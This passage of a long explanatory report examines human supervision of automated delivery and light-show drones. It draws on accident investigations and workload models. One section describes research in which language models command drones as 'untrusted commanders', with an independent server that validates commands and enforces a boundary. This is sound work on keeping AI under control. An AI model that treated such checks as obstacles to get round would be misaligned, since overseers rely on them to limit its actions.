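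The NTSB found that the probable cause was the unmanned aircraft system's failure to keep clear of an obstacle. However, its findings also list "Aircraft control - Pilot" under "Personnel issues". This is a database category, and the NTSB does not assign blame. But it shows how easily an accident is linked to the pilot, even when the purpose of the flight was to test an automatic manoeuvre.

Someone will still have to answer for each flight, but that person does not have to be the pilot. CSIS notes that the proposed US rule would shift the burden of compliance from individual pilots to the operating company. This makes sense if the company keeps records that let an investigator reconstruct a flight, and if the law makes it liable for what goes wrong. A supervisor who cannot change the software, the route or the staffing is poorly placed to take responsibility for them.

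### The case for flying without a supervisor

People react too slowly to deal with many of the hazards that supposedly justify their presence. The US Navy measured an average pilot reaction time of 12.5 seconds, more than three times as long as the fall at Pendleton. An MK30 at its top cruising speed covers about 400 metres in that time. If a helicopter is approaching it head-on at 180 kilometres per hour, the gap closes by about a kilometre before the average pilot reacts. A supervisor who has watched hundreds of uneventful flights may be paying less attention than the pilots the Navy measured.

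People also cause accidents. One aircraft probably crashed because its operator used an insufficiently charged battery, according to the Aviation Safety Network's accident database (*ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 347993*, 2023). A health check that blocks take-off below a set charge would prevent this more reliably than reminding staff.

A crash in England shows that having a backup pilot can create a hazard. On 25 March 2025, a 39-kilogram Phoenix Wings Orca drone was flying from a farm to a field beside a hospital in Coventry. The remote pilot sat at a control station some miles away, and a safety pilot stood at the landing site with a hand controller, ready to take over. According to *PW Orca* (2025), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, a switch on the hand controller was in the "disarm" position, so the drone's motors stopped as soon as it came within the controller's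 range. Disarming also disabled the parachute, which would otherwise have opened automatically. The drone fell from 60 metres into a wood open to the public, about 250 metres from an outdoor activity centre.

The manufacturer had foreseen the mistake and designed the drone to ignore a "disarm" signal on first contact, responding only after the switch had moved to "arm" and back. But in November 2024 it added a filter for signal glitches, with a 200-millisecond delay. The filter defeated the protection, and the manufacturer had not repeated the test that would have revealed this.

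The manufacturer told the AAIB that a safety pilot was unnecessary and made the system more complicated. Operators flew the aircraft in eight countries, and only this one used a safety pilot. The manufacturer had an interest in making that argument, since its bug completed the chain of events, but the stray signal would not have occurred without a second controller. CHIRP, a British programme for confidential safety reports, expects such errors to become more likely as pilots hand control of drones to colleagues further along a route.

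A simple formula shows why this objection gets stronger as drones improve. Let *p* be the share of flights with a fault that a person could correct, *s* the chance that the person corrects it, and *w* the chance that the person wrecks a healthy flight. The number of aircraft saved per flight is then

*ps* − (1 − *p*)*w*.

As an invented example, suppose that one flight in 10,000 has such a fault, the supervisor corrects half of them, and the supervisor causes a crash on one healthy flight in 50,000. In a million flights, the supervisor saves 50 aircraft and causes 20 crashes. If better engineering makes the faults ten times rarer and nothing else changes, the supervisor saves 5 aircraft and still causes 20 crashes. Healthy flights outnumber faulty ones so heavily that even a very low rate of harmful interventions can cancel the benefit.

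Real values for the formula are scarce. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) reports preliminary results from drone flights between hospitals, cancer centres and test ranges in upstate New York. With more autonomy, the aircraft strayed less from their waypoints but flew less efficiently, and the operators' performance and awareness hardly changed. The study had few highly autonomous flights and a small, homogeneous group of pilots, which may be why it found so little difference.

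The alternative to relying on a distracted person is a contingency procedure that works. The MK30's procedure succeeded in Waco and failed in the test with the cart. The NTSB also investigated a 2019 contingency landing in Texas that substantially damaged a Boeing cargo drone. The pilot did not control the drone's path, speed or attitude during that flight. Both failures happened in testing, which is where they should happen, but they show that a procedure should be called "well-tested" only on the basis of its results, including results with obstacles on the ground and a second hazard in the air.

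The case against supervision succeeds against having a person wait to take control of a single aircraft within seconds. It is weak against giving people the authority to stop, ground or redirect a fleet, which they exercise over minutes or days. At Tolleson, there were more than seven minutes in which to make the useful decision. Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and announced that they would resume the day after that (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). The Orca's operator grounded the type until it had revalidated it, and the manufacturer warned its other customers. None of these decisions required manual flying skill or quick reactions.

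The consequences of a mistake differ too. A wrong control input can destroy an aircraft, while an unnecessary pause in launches mostly delays parcels. Stopping flights already under way is riskier. Ordering a hundred drones to land at once would scatter them across a city, so the person or software with that authority needs less drastic options, such as closing one corridor and sending aircraft home by another.

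### AI models in command

The software in these accidents followed rules that engineers had written in advance. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can respond to situations for which nobody wrote a rule, which might weaken the argument that a person is needed to handle unforeseen events. In 2026 researchers published tests in which such models commanded drones while a conventional autopilot kept the aircraft stable.

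*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server that passes a language model's commands, such as "take off" or "fly to these coordinates", to an ordinary drone autopilot. In more than 1,000 simulated flights, eleven models attempted ten missions, six of which involved flying. Eight models completed 90% to 100% of the flying missions. Models from five companies then flew real quadcopters on a mission they had not seen before, and succeeded in all ten attempts.

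A 90% completion rate is impressive for general-purpose models, but it means one failed mission in ten, which is far from good enough to remove the supervisor. The roughly 1,000 flights were also spread over eleven models, so even a perfect score would rest on about 100 flights and be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of about one in four.

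Results were worse on long flights. A fixed script completed a 37.8-minute survey mission and withstood a four-minute loss of its connection to the server. When a language model supervised the same mission, six of the nine scored trials failed. Ramos Silva and Burke attribute these failures largely to how the system stored information. Only the model's working memory held the overall plan. The server had information about individual legs, but its reports on them were worded as if they covered the whole mission, and the models acted on those reports. Some failures therefore came from the researchers' own tools, which they repaired before flying the affected trials again. Better software design may fix much of the problem without a more capable model.

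Ramos Silva and Burke treated the model as an "untrusted commander". Their server checked every command, asked for confirmation of dangerous ones, kept a log and enforced a boundary independently of the model. No aircraft left the permitted zone in 110 trials that tested for violations. This was at least partly due to the boundary, which would have worked just as well with a less capable model. A human safety pilot stood by when real aircraft were used.

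Other researchers have a model write the flight program beforehand, so that there is time to check it. In *AeroEval*, Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026) tested programs for missions such as searching an area and then following a target. One stage checked whether the code was valid and matched the request. The other ran the program in a simulator to look for collisions, gaps in coverage and missed events. If a program failed, the model received a diagnosis and could try again up to three times. The success rate rose from 34% (17 of 50 runs) with a single attempt to 88% (44 of 50) with both stages. It averaged 44% with only the code checks and 56% with only the simulator checks.

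Those runs used o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, so the 34% success rate on the first attempt understates what newer models can do. The same model also wrote the programs and did much of the checking, so it could misread a request the same way both times. When the attempts run out, the system refers the mission to a person. Astu and colleagues also keep real flights supervised, and say that passing their checks does not formally guarantee safety.

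Both studies count completed missions, but for supervision it matters more how often a model would notice a new crane, or correctly refuse to launch after another drone had vanished. A model that did both reliably would remove much of the reason for having a person watch for surprises. It could plausibly answer a fire service's questions as well. It would not settle who pays for the damage, and it could make shared faults worse. If one model commands 500 drones, its mistakes affect them all, and an overnight update from its supplier changes all 500 at once. Something similar happened at Pendleton, where a software update brought down two aircraft in four minutes.

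## How a supervisor notices, decides and intervenes, and where this fails

A fleet supervisor has to complete several steps before a warning prevents an accident, and a mistake at any step makes the earlier ones useless. Suppose a motor starts to overheat on the drone carrying medicine. The ground software raises an alert, or the supervisor spots the rising temperature. The supervisor works out that the motor will probably fail before the drone gets home, chooses a reserved landing spot, sends the command and checks that the drone is descending.

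| Step | What the supervisor needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A measurement of the right thing, and an alert when it leaves its limits | There is no alert, or there are too many; attention has drifted |
| Understand | A display that points to a cause; knowledge of the aircraft | One shared fault looks like many small ones; the supervisor trusts the automation to cope |
| Choose | A few options with known consequences, and the authority to use them | Every option looks risky; others press for the flight to go on; two people leave the decision to each other |
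| Command | A control that reaches the right aircraft in one action | The supervisor selects the wrong aircraft or none; the link is down |
| Check | A reading of what the aircraft is doing | The display confirms the command but not the movement |

### Docklands: 500 drones in too much wind

On the evening of 14 July 2023, 500 drones took off from a wharf in Docklands, Melbourne, for a light show over the harbour, and 427 of them ended up in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) reconstructs the flight almost second by second from a recording of the control station's screen. Unlike delivery drones, light-show drones follow timed waypoints as little as 1.5 metres apart, with no sensors to keep them from hitting one another. But the supervision is similar, because a pilot watches automated aircraft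 on a screen and steps in when something goes wrong.

The drones could fly safely in winds of up to 8 metres per second. Thirteen minutes before launch, a handheld meter on the wharf read 7. The pilot pointed out that nobody had measured the wind at the height of the show, but the copilot thought the conditions were suitable, and they took no more readings. Five weeks earlier, the company had revised its wind plan to include the option of sending up a single "weather drone". The checklists did not mention this option, the pilot did not know about the change, and the crew did not send one up.

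The pilot had many other things to deal with. Moving the show to avoid a boat's mast took 18 of the last 30 minutes, although someone who knew the software could have done it in about five. The show was ten minutes long, and the port authority had closed the harbour for only 15. The client wanted updates, and the company's new chief executive had travelled to watch. The copilot, who should have dealt with these people, was senior to the pilot as the company's chief remote pilot but had flown only one show in the previous six months.

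The wind exceeded the limit within 20 seconds of the launch command. The software displayed this in the top right corner of the screen, as a figure calculated from the drones' tilt and motor speed. A software update in April had added this readout, but neither crew member knew it existed, and it gave no alert.

The pilot did notice other symptoms. Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, 45 of them showed errors, and another 78 drones showed errors in the next 30 seconds. Most of these errors meant that a drone was out of position, and under the procedures the pilot only had to monitor such a drone unless it kept drifting further away. The copilot was watching the sky, as the manual required, and also saw drones out of place. Neither of them connected these signs with the wind.

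At 18:31:11, about half a minute after the wind passed the limit, the swarm automatically moved out over the harbour, where the wind reached 18.5 metres per second. At 18:31:43 the pilot ordered the drones to hold, but had not selected any, so the command reached none of them. A second attempt five seconds later reached every connected drone, but even at full power the motors could not keep the drones in place and in the air. Most of them sank into the harbour while the screen still showed "L", for loiter. By 18:32:50 the control station had lost contact with almost 400 drones.

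Supervision therefore failed first at noticing the wind and then at understanding the errors. The missed selection delayed the pilot by only five seconds, but more than a minute passed between the first errors and the first attempt to hold. The pilot's procedure also did not fit the problem. It called for bringing back drones with autopilot failures one at a time, which makes sense when only one aircraft is faulty. The pilot had never seen more than one such failure at once, and that night there were up to ten.

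The Australian Transport Safety Bureau did not count the missing wind alert as a cause of the accident, reasoning that a crew who had never heard of the readout might not have understood an alert from it. This seems too cautious, because a pop-up reading "wind above limit" needs little explanation, and both crew members told investigators they would have ended the show if they had known. The bureau did recommend an alert. The manufacturer agreed that one was technically possible but did not commit to adding it.

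### Missed alarms, misplaced trust and lost practice

More alerts do not always help a supervisor. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in 10,000 flights, and a monitor catches 99% of such faults but also raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy flights. Over 10,000 flights it will raise about 101 alarms, of which only one is real, so a supervisor who gets used to dismissing them will be right about 99% of the time.

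The Docklands software tried to deal with this by colour-coding errors: red for immediate action, orange for drones that would return by themselves and blue for monitoring. Its weakness was that it classified each drone's errors separately. One drone 80 centimetres out of position is routine, but 123 drones with errors in the first minute is an emergency, even if each error would be harmless alone. A better display would count the errors and raise a single alert about the pattern. It would do the same for a delivery fleet if ten drones in one district all started using more battery than planned.

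Over-trust is harder to fix, because it usually comes from real experience. The Docklands pilot had flown more than 30 shows without incident, and the company had never cancelled one because of wind. But 30 successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate of about one in ten, and they are weak evidence about windy nights if most of the shows took place in calm weather. The bureau lists continuation bias, the tendency to stick with a plan after conditions have changed, among the pressures on the pilot.

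People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as the watch goes on, even if they are conscientious. Operators can shorten the watches, give supervisors some useful work to do, or insert simulated faults and record how long people take to respond. They can then compare these response times with the time a real fault would allow. Too much work is the opposite danger, and researchers measure it in workload experiments.

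Supervisors can also fail because they lack practice. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that machines take over the routine work through which operators keep up their skills and leave them with the rare, difficult cases. At Docklands, the copilot admitted to being "rusty", and the pilot had to telephone a colleague to find out how to move the show. The company required proficiency checks every 12 months, or every 24 for people who flew at least four shows a year. A new version of the software did not trigger a check, so a pilot could have used it for up to two years before anyone tested their understanding of it.

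Supervising more aircraft can give a person more practice at intervening. If one flight in 10,000 needs a real intervention, a person supervising a single drone that makes three deliveries an hour will wait, on average, 3,333 working hours for one, or more than a year and a half. With 20 such drones, the wait falls to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Once a month is still not much practice for an emergency skill, so simulator training would remain worthwhile.

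### The commands a supervisor gives

Names vary, but supervisors of automated drones mostly choose from a short list of commands:

| Command | What the aircraft does | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hovers, or circles if it cannot hover | The supervisor needs time to find out more | It uses battery, and strong wind can make it impossible |
| Reroute | Flies a new path that the software has checked | A storm, a closed block of airspace or a new crane lies ahead | The new path conflicts with other flights |
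| Return | Flies back to base | The aircraft is faulty but can still fly | The battery runs out, or other aircraft are in the way |
| Land | Descends where it is or at a reserved spot | The aircraft may soon fall | There is somebody underneath |
| Pause the fleet | Take-offs stop; aircraft in the air finish, hold or return | An aircraft is lost and nobody knows why | Too many aircraft come back at once |

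A command that is safe for one aircraft may be dangerous when sent to all of them at once. The Docklands drones could return individually, but sending the whole swarm home was likely to cause collisions because none could detect the others. Delivery drones fly much further apart, but they converge when they return to the same base. Software therefore needs to stagger a mass return, and the supervisor should be able to order the return with one command instead of working out the sequence.

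Cutting the motors is the last resort, and software can also do this. Britain's AAIB investigated a light show in which one of 540 drones climbed out of formation. Vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted its altitude estimate, so the autopilot calculated that the drone was sinking and added thrust. At 196 metres it was outside its geofence, the virtual boundary of the flight area, and the motors cut out automatically. It landed in a hedge 50 metres outside the area the organisers had kept clear. The cut-off worked as designed, but the clear area was too small for a fall from that height.

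The table omits steering because it is seldom the best option. The link adds delay, and steering takes continuous attention, so a supervisor who steers one drone stops watching the rest. Steering skill also fades fastest when the autopilot does nearly all the flying. The Docklands crew had a hand controller for drones that could not get home by themselves. The copilot used it to take control of a runaway drone and then, on the pilot's order, switched off its motors.

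### Eight seconds to avoid a helicopter

Some hazards leave no time for a command. The following example is illustrative. A helicopter flies at 51 metres per second straight towards a drone flying at 30, and a sensor detects it when they are 2,000 metres apart. They close at 81 metres per second, so they will meet in 24.7 seconds. If the supervisor takes 15 seconds to notice and decide, slightly longer than the US Navy's average for undistracted pilots, and the link adds 2 seconds, then

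24.7 − 15 − 2 = 7.7 seconds

remain for the manoeuvre. A drone that descends at 5 metres per second will be only 38 metres lower by then. Turning works better. If the drone could turn through a right angle instantly and the helicopter held its course, they would pass about 315 metres apart:

| Delay before the drone turns | Distance left at the turn | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second (software on board) | 1,919 m | About 970 m |
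| 17 seconds (supervisor as above) | 623 m | About 315 m |
| 22 seconds (supervisor looks away for 5 seconds) | 218 m | About 110 m |
| 25 seconds | None | Collision |

Real turns take a few seconds, so the true distances would be smaller. A supervisor could succeed in this example, but five seconds of inattention would remove about two-thirds of the margin, and eight seconds would remove all of it. An operator cannot guarantee that a person who watches a screen all day will never look away for eight seconds.

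The distance at which the system detects the helicopter matters more than the supervisor's reactions. If the helicopter broadcasts its position and appears on the display 10 kilometres away, it and the drone will meet in about two minutes, which leaves the supervisor ample time to telephone someone or move the drone. If it broadcasts nothing and a microphone picks it up at 1,000 metres, they will meet in 12 seconds, before this supervisor has decided anything, so the software has to deal with the hazard.

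A supervisor can be responsible for a hazard if it leaves enough time for a slow reaction, the link delay and the manoeuvre. The test uses a slow reaction rather than an average one because many reactions take longer than the average. By this test, software has to handle gusts, failed motors, aircraft detected late and departures from the permitted area. A supervisor can deal with an approaching storm, a police request to clear an area, a report of a new crane or the unexplained loss of another drone. A supervisor can also judge a doubtful drop point, because the drone can hover while they look at the picture.

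The software and the supervisor can share the response to hazards that fall in between. The software acts first, for example by turning away from the helicopter, and the supervisor then decides whether the drone should continue, go home or land. This gives the supervisor minutes instead of seconds to decide, but only if the drone has somewhere safe to wait and enough battery. At Docklands the drone could not wait safely because the wind over the harbour was too strong for hovering.

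### When the command link fails

Supervision stops when the command link fails, but the aircraft cannot detect the failure at once because it can only measure the time since the last message arrived. Brief gaps are common, and a drone that turned back at every one would rarely complete a delivery, so engineers set how long it waits before responding. With a ten-second wait, a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres before it responds.

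What a drone does after losing its link depends on its settings. Typically, it holds for a short time in case the link recovers, then returns to base, or lands at a reserved spot if the battery is too low. If it is nearly at its destination, finishing the planned route may be safer than turning round. The supervisor needs to know which of these will happen. With the last known position and the contingency route on the screen, they can tell an air traffic controller where the drone will be in three minutes and keep other drones out of its way.

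Links can also fail in only one direction. If the aircraft's reports stop arriving but commands still get through, the supervisor can order a landing but can't see whether it happens. The aircraft may not start its contingency procedure, since it is still receiving messages. If only the commands are lost, the supervisor can watch the aircraft fly towards a hazard but can't intervene. Ground software should therefore confirm to the aircraft that its reports are arriving, so that a failure in either direction triggers the procedure.

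Delayed commands can also be dangerous. If a "land" command waits in a queue for 40 seconds until the link recovers, the aircraft may by then be above a road. Giving each command an expiry time prevents this. After a reconnection, the supervisor should check what the aircraft is doing before sending a new command.

A network failure may cut off 50 drones at once, and a contingency procedure tested on one aircraft can then send all 50 to the same landing pad. Australia's aviation regulator had required the Docklands company to have a suitable lost-link response as a condition of its permission. When contact ended, some of the drones were holding, some were returning and others were landing. The crew could not have told rescuers from the last picture on the screen where each drone would come down.

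### Handing over an unhealthy aircraft

When one aircraft in a group develops a problem, a supervisor can neglect either that aircraft or the others. Handing the "unhealthy" aircraft to a colleague, as NASA's Langley Research Center plans to do, avoids this. According to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), the decision to hand over depends on whether the supervisor can deal with the problem quickly or must give it sustained attention. Confirming a changed landing spot takes seconds and hardly justifies a handover, but guiding a drone with a weak battery across a town may take ten minutes. Langley's team has drawn up decision diagrams for these cases and was preparing to publish them with advice on how to arrange teams and links.

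The supervisor could instead keep the unhealthy aircraft and hand over the healthy ones. The person who spotted the problem already understands it, and a handover always loses some information. But a supervisor with ten drones would have to transfer nine, while Langley's method requires only one transfer. Langley's method looks better for slow problems that are easy to explain. If the aircraft may fall within a minute, the supervisor should probably deal with it alone and let the others hold.

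A handover is safe only if it's clear at every moment who has control. Otherwise both supervisors may assume that the other is acting, or both may send commands. In the Coventry crash, a second controller stopped the motors of a drone flying normally. In a sensible routine, the first supervisor names the aircraft and the problem, and the second reads back the aircraft's position, battery level and current command, then says that they have control. The software should accept commands from only one of them at a time.

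At the meeting that Aptima summarised, Chris Lyman of the US Army said the system also has to verify that the person taking over is entitled to control the aircraft and that nobody has compromised the system. He was describing military operations, but a delivery company whose pilots sit in several cities needs similar checks. These checks also have to be fast, since a forgotten password could take up all the time the handover was meant to save.

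Langley's method suits faults that affect one aircraft at a time. A dedicated colleague can look after one aircraft with a weak battery, perhaps two. When a gale or a bad update affects a hundred aircraft, there are not enough colleagues, and the supervisor needs a command for the whole fleet.

### Orlando: a mistake before take-off

On 21 December 2024, another 500-drone light show went wrong at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. The night was clear, with a light wind. Drones collided soon after take-off. One flew into the crowd and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery.

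Most of the errors happened on the ground. According to *NTSB* (2026), radio station WDBO's account of the investigators' final report, the centre of the show was about five metres off in the software, and the heading was off by about seven degrees. The show ended up some 18 metres closer to the spectators. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. Twelve days earlier, the company, Sky Elements, had also reduced the buffer around its geofence from five metres to one, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting, so a stray drone could go further before its failsafe acted.

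The crew also faced a distraction. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones would not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the wireless network and restarted the whole fleet, after which the system showed green for every drone except two, which they removed. But the file with the final flight paths had never been sent to the drones. The green lights showed only the health of each drone, not whether the show was in the right place.

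At an Orlando drone show, the layers of drones rose unevenly at lift-off, then collided as they moved towards their first picture. The drone that struck a boy was in the air for less than a minute, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). It climbed to 42 metres, hovered briefly and came down, reaching up to 106 kilometres per hour and hitting him at about 72. FOX 35 Orlando reports that the pilot lost control of 43 drones, but the recovery figures in the preliminary report add up to about 48, including five that probably fell into the lake.

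The pilot saw the collisions and decided to let the show continue. He told investigators that pausing involved several steps and that recovering drones mid-show could create new hazards. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without further trouble. The decision probably made no difference to the boy, because the drone that hit him was out of control within a minute of take-off. But it left more than 400 drones flying near a crowd after a failure nobody had yet explained. It is hard to judge from the published accounts whether a pause would have been safer, and it would have been hard for the pilot to judge in a few seconds.

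Supervision at Orlando first failed well before launch, when nobody noticed the error because nobody had compared the settings with the drones' actual position. It failed again when the pilot had to choose what to do, because he had no quick and safe way to stop. The Docklands crew missed a change in the weather, whereas the Orlando error was already in the laptop and the pilot could have found it without hurrying. He later told investigators that "another 5–10 minutes of pushback" and one more run through the checklist might have made the difference.

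### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to a person in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure may absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, public attention settled more on the operators and pilots than on the systems that had confused them.

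The Orlando case partly fits. WDBO reports that the probable cause was the remote pilot's failure to position the centre of the show over the launch site. The investigators also found that the company had no formal process for a second person to check such settings. Sky Elements responded that its established procedures "were not followed that night", which shifts the emphasis back to the crew. But a procedure that relies on one person never making a typing mistake will eventually fail, whoever that person is, and this pilot had many opportunities to make one in about 300 shows over three years.

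But he did have real control before the launch, when he could check the settings and could have delayed the show, though that would have been hard with a crowd waiting. It is reasonable to hold him partly responsible for that stage, but much less reasonable to blame him for what happened in the air, when he had seconds to act and no good command to give. The legal case has not simply followed the probable cause either. The boy's mother sued the city and the company, and FOX 35 Orlando reports that the parties have reached a confidential settlement, which a judge still has to approve.

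Elish's idea can be taken too far. If every operator's mistake counts as a design fault, nobody at the control station has much reason to be careful, and a pilot who refuses to launch in a strong wind loses their best argument for refusing, that they are responsible. It is fairer to ask of each decision whether the person had the necessary information, the time to use it and the authority to act, and whether the command would have worked. The Docklands pilot had the authority to cancel and knew before launch that the wind was probably stronger higher up. Once the drones were over the harbour, the pilot's commands would not have worked, however skilled the pilot was.

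Both companies now rely more on precautions taken before take-off. The Docklands company now uses two approved pilots at every show, sends up single drones to test the wind, sets several points at which the crew must decide whether to continue, and keeps other people away from the crew in the final minutes. Sky Elements requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, independent checks of the settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings.

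A second pilot is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Two people were at the Docklands control station, and neither knew about the wind readout. Independent checking works only if the second person uses a different source, for example by measuring the position of the launch grid instead of reading it from the same laptop. Software could do this more reliably. Drones in a light show already report their positions, so the control station can compare the middle of the grid with the programmed centre and prevent the show from starting if they are five metres apart.

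Engineers could also design the stop command as carefully as the show. Each stage of a flight could include safe places to pause, and the crew could test these in rehearsal and order a pause with one button. For delivery drones, these places might be holding points away from schools and busy roads. Investigators also need a record of what the screen displayed and when. At Docklands, such a recording showed that the wind warning was a small number in a corner, which is useful evidence about why the pilot did not react to it.

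## How many aircraft one person can supervise

At Docklands and Orlando, one pilot was in charge of 500 drones. Light-show companies can work at that ratio because a drone that is working normally needs no input from the pilot between take-off and landing. Problems arise when dozens or hundreds of drones need attention in the same minute. A limit on the number of aircraft per person is therefore hard to justify without knowing how often aircraft need attention, how long each case takes and how many cases occur at once.

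### Fan-out and event load

Fan-out, a measure from robotics, is the number of machines that one person has time to supervise. Researchers calculate it by dividing the average interval at which a machine needs attention by the average time the person spends on it each time. If a drone needs one minute of attention every ten minutes, its fan-out is 10.

Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, calculated a fan-out for simulated building inspections. In trial runs, they timed pilots on the three jobs that the drones could not do alone:

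| Job | Times per drone per hour | Time each | Attention per drone per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaunching after a charge | 6.8 | 5 s | 34 s |
| Planning a new route | 3.4 | 51 s | 175 s |
| Taking manual control after a collision warning or a loss of satellite positioning | 3.4 | 38 s | 131 s |
| Total | 13.7 | 25 s on average | 339 s |

Each drone needs 339 seconds of attention per hour, so one person has time for 3,600 ÷ 339 = 10.6 drones. Xu and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because the times come from a simulation with reliable automation. On real flights, link delays and poor video would probably make each intervention longer.

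Event load is the same idea turned round. It gives the share of a supervisor's time that a fleet of a given size takes up:

U = N × events per flight hour × minutes per event / 60

The fan-out is the fleet size at which U = 1, when the supervisor has no spare time. The first two rows below use invented event rates, and the third uses the inspection figures.

| Events per flight hour | Minutes per event | U with 20 aircraft | U with 100 aircraft | Fan-out |
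|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 600 |
| 13.7 | 0.41 | 1.9 | 9.4 | 10.6 |

If each aircraft has one event every two flight hours, a supervisor can look after 20 aircraft but not 100. If events are ten times rarer, 100 aircraft take up only a sixth of the supervisor's time. A ratio of 1:100 can therefore be reckless or easy, depending on how often events occur, which the ratio doesn't show. JARUS suggests counting takeover requests per hour, which would provide this information.

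A fleet becomes hard to manage well before U reaches 1, because events do not wait their turn. If they arrive at random, the chance that a new one finds the supervisor busy is equal to U. With 20 aircraft and 0.5 events an hour, that is already one event in three. Queueing theory also gives the average wait, which for events of exactly two minutes is U/(1 − U) minutes:

| Aircraft (0.5 events per hour) | U | Average wait |
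|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.33 | 30 seconds |
| 48 | 0.80 | 4 minutes |
| 54 | 0.90 | 9 minutes |
| 57 | 0.95 | 19 minutes |

Increasing the number of aircraft from 48 to 54 more than doubles the wait. A drone hovering over a doubtful drop point can perhaps wait four minutes, but one with a failing battery can't. The longest safe wait is therefore a better basis for a limit than the fan-out, which is calculated as if the supervisor could work without a break and no aircraft ever needed urgent attention.

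Sharing aircraft between supervisors shortens the queue. If two people share 40 aircraft at the same event rate, a new event finds both of them busy about one time in six instead of one in three. This assumes that the length of events varies at random and that both people know who is dealing with what. According to Aptima, Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, said at the m:N Working Group's meeting in July 2025 that going from one operator to two had caused confusion in some operations where the roles were less defined.

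### When every aircraft needs help at once

These formulas treat events as independent, so a problem with one drone does not make a problem with another more likely. That is reasonable for worn motors and dogs under the drop point, but wrong for weather, which can affect many drones at once.

In the earlier example of 20 aircraft with 0.5 events an hour each, the supervisor normally handles one two-minute event every six minutes. If a storm means that all 20 need a new route or a landing place at once, the supervisor has 40 minutes of work, and the last aircraft waits 38 minutes. With 100 aircraft, the last one waits more than three hours, long after a small drone would have run out of battery and come down.

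Such a storm barely changes the average event load. If one comes once in 100 hours of operation, it raises U for the 20 aircraft from 0.333 to 0.340. An operator could report a comfortable average for months and still have a fleet that nobody can manage during a storm, when supervision is most needed. A network failure or a bad software update has the same effect.

A command for the whole fleet removes the queue. If the supervisor can pause all deliveries and send every aircraft to a safe place with one order, responding to the storm takes perhaps two minutes, whether there are 20 aircraft or 100. The number of aircraft one person can supervise then depends on whether the software can carry out that order safely.

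One of the m:N Working Group's subgroups prefers an m:E:N ratio, where E stands for exceptions, the situations that need a person. According to Aptima, the subgroup has classified exceptions by seven characteristics and wants to run many randomized simulations of how they build up in a supervisor's queue. It was still preparing the simulation in July 2025. Adding E is an improvement, provided that the simulation includes exceptions that affect many aircraft at once.

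### The effort of watching

Fan-out and event load count interventions, but a supervisor also spends effort on watching aircraft that turn out to need nothing. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, describe this effort with a logarithmic model ("PIC" stands for pilot in command):

w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload, a is the workload of watching one aircraft, n is the number of aircraft, and r sets how fast the workload grows. They chose r = 0.5, which gives the following results:

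| Aircraft | Workload, logarithmic model | Workload, linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1a | 1a |
| 20 | 2.5a | 20a |
| 100 | 3.3a | 100a |
| 500 | 4.1a | 500a |

Each doubling of the fleet adds the same amount, about 0.35a, so going from 50 aircraft to 100 adds no more than going from 10 to 20. The reasoning is that a person watching highly automated drones scans a map for anything out of place rather than studying each symbol in turn. The linear model, the default in the team's modelling software, suits a job in which every extra aircraft needs its own handling.

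The logarithmic shape is plausible, but the numbers are less certain than the formula suggests. The team chose r = 0.5 based on earlier projects and did not fit it to Wing's pilots. The workload of watching 100 aircraft is 1.5a with r = 0.1 and 5.6a with r = 1. The formula also doesn't give a maximum fleet size. Finding one requires measuring a and deciding how much workload is too much. The formula covers only watching, so any interventions add to the workload.

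### The Oregon State–Wing experiment

Adams and colleagues, most of whom work at Oregon State University, tested seven of Wing's pilots on the company's delivery interface and flight simulator. They discarded one pilot's results because the simulator settings were wrong. The other six pilots were all men, with between one month and four and a half years in the job.

Each pilot supervised two hours of simulated deliveries over a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth. In the first session, three pilots had drones flying from 10 nests (Wing's name for its bases), and the other three had a similar number of drones spread over 24 nests. In the second session, later the same day, all six pilots had the larger fleet, flying from 24 nests.

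Each hour consisted of six ten-minute blocks in the same order: an ordinary period, an encounter with one crewed aircraft, a second ordinary period, an encounter with two crewed aircraft, a third ordinary period, and a change to bad weather. The pilots watched a display of aircraft that broadcast their positions, a map of the drones, a text weather report and a chat window. They had to pause deliveries if a crewed aircraft came too low and too close. The team designed the encounters so that they would not require a pause, but the bad weather did.

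The team measured workload by recording the pilots' heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and forearm muscle activity. An algorithm turned these signals into a score from 0 to 100, where 20 to 59 counts as normal and 60 or more as overload. The pilots also rated their own workload and answered questions about the situation.

| | 10 nests, smaller fleet | 24 nests, smaller fleet | 24 nests, larger fleet |
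|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average number of drones in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Highest number in flight | 33 | 32 | 96 |
| Workload predicted by the model | 78 | 78 | 92 |
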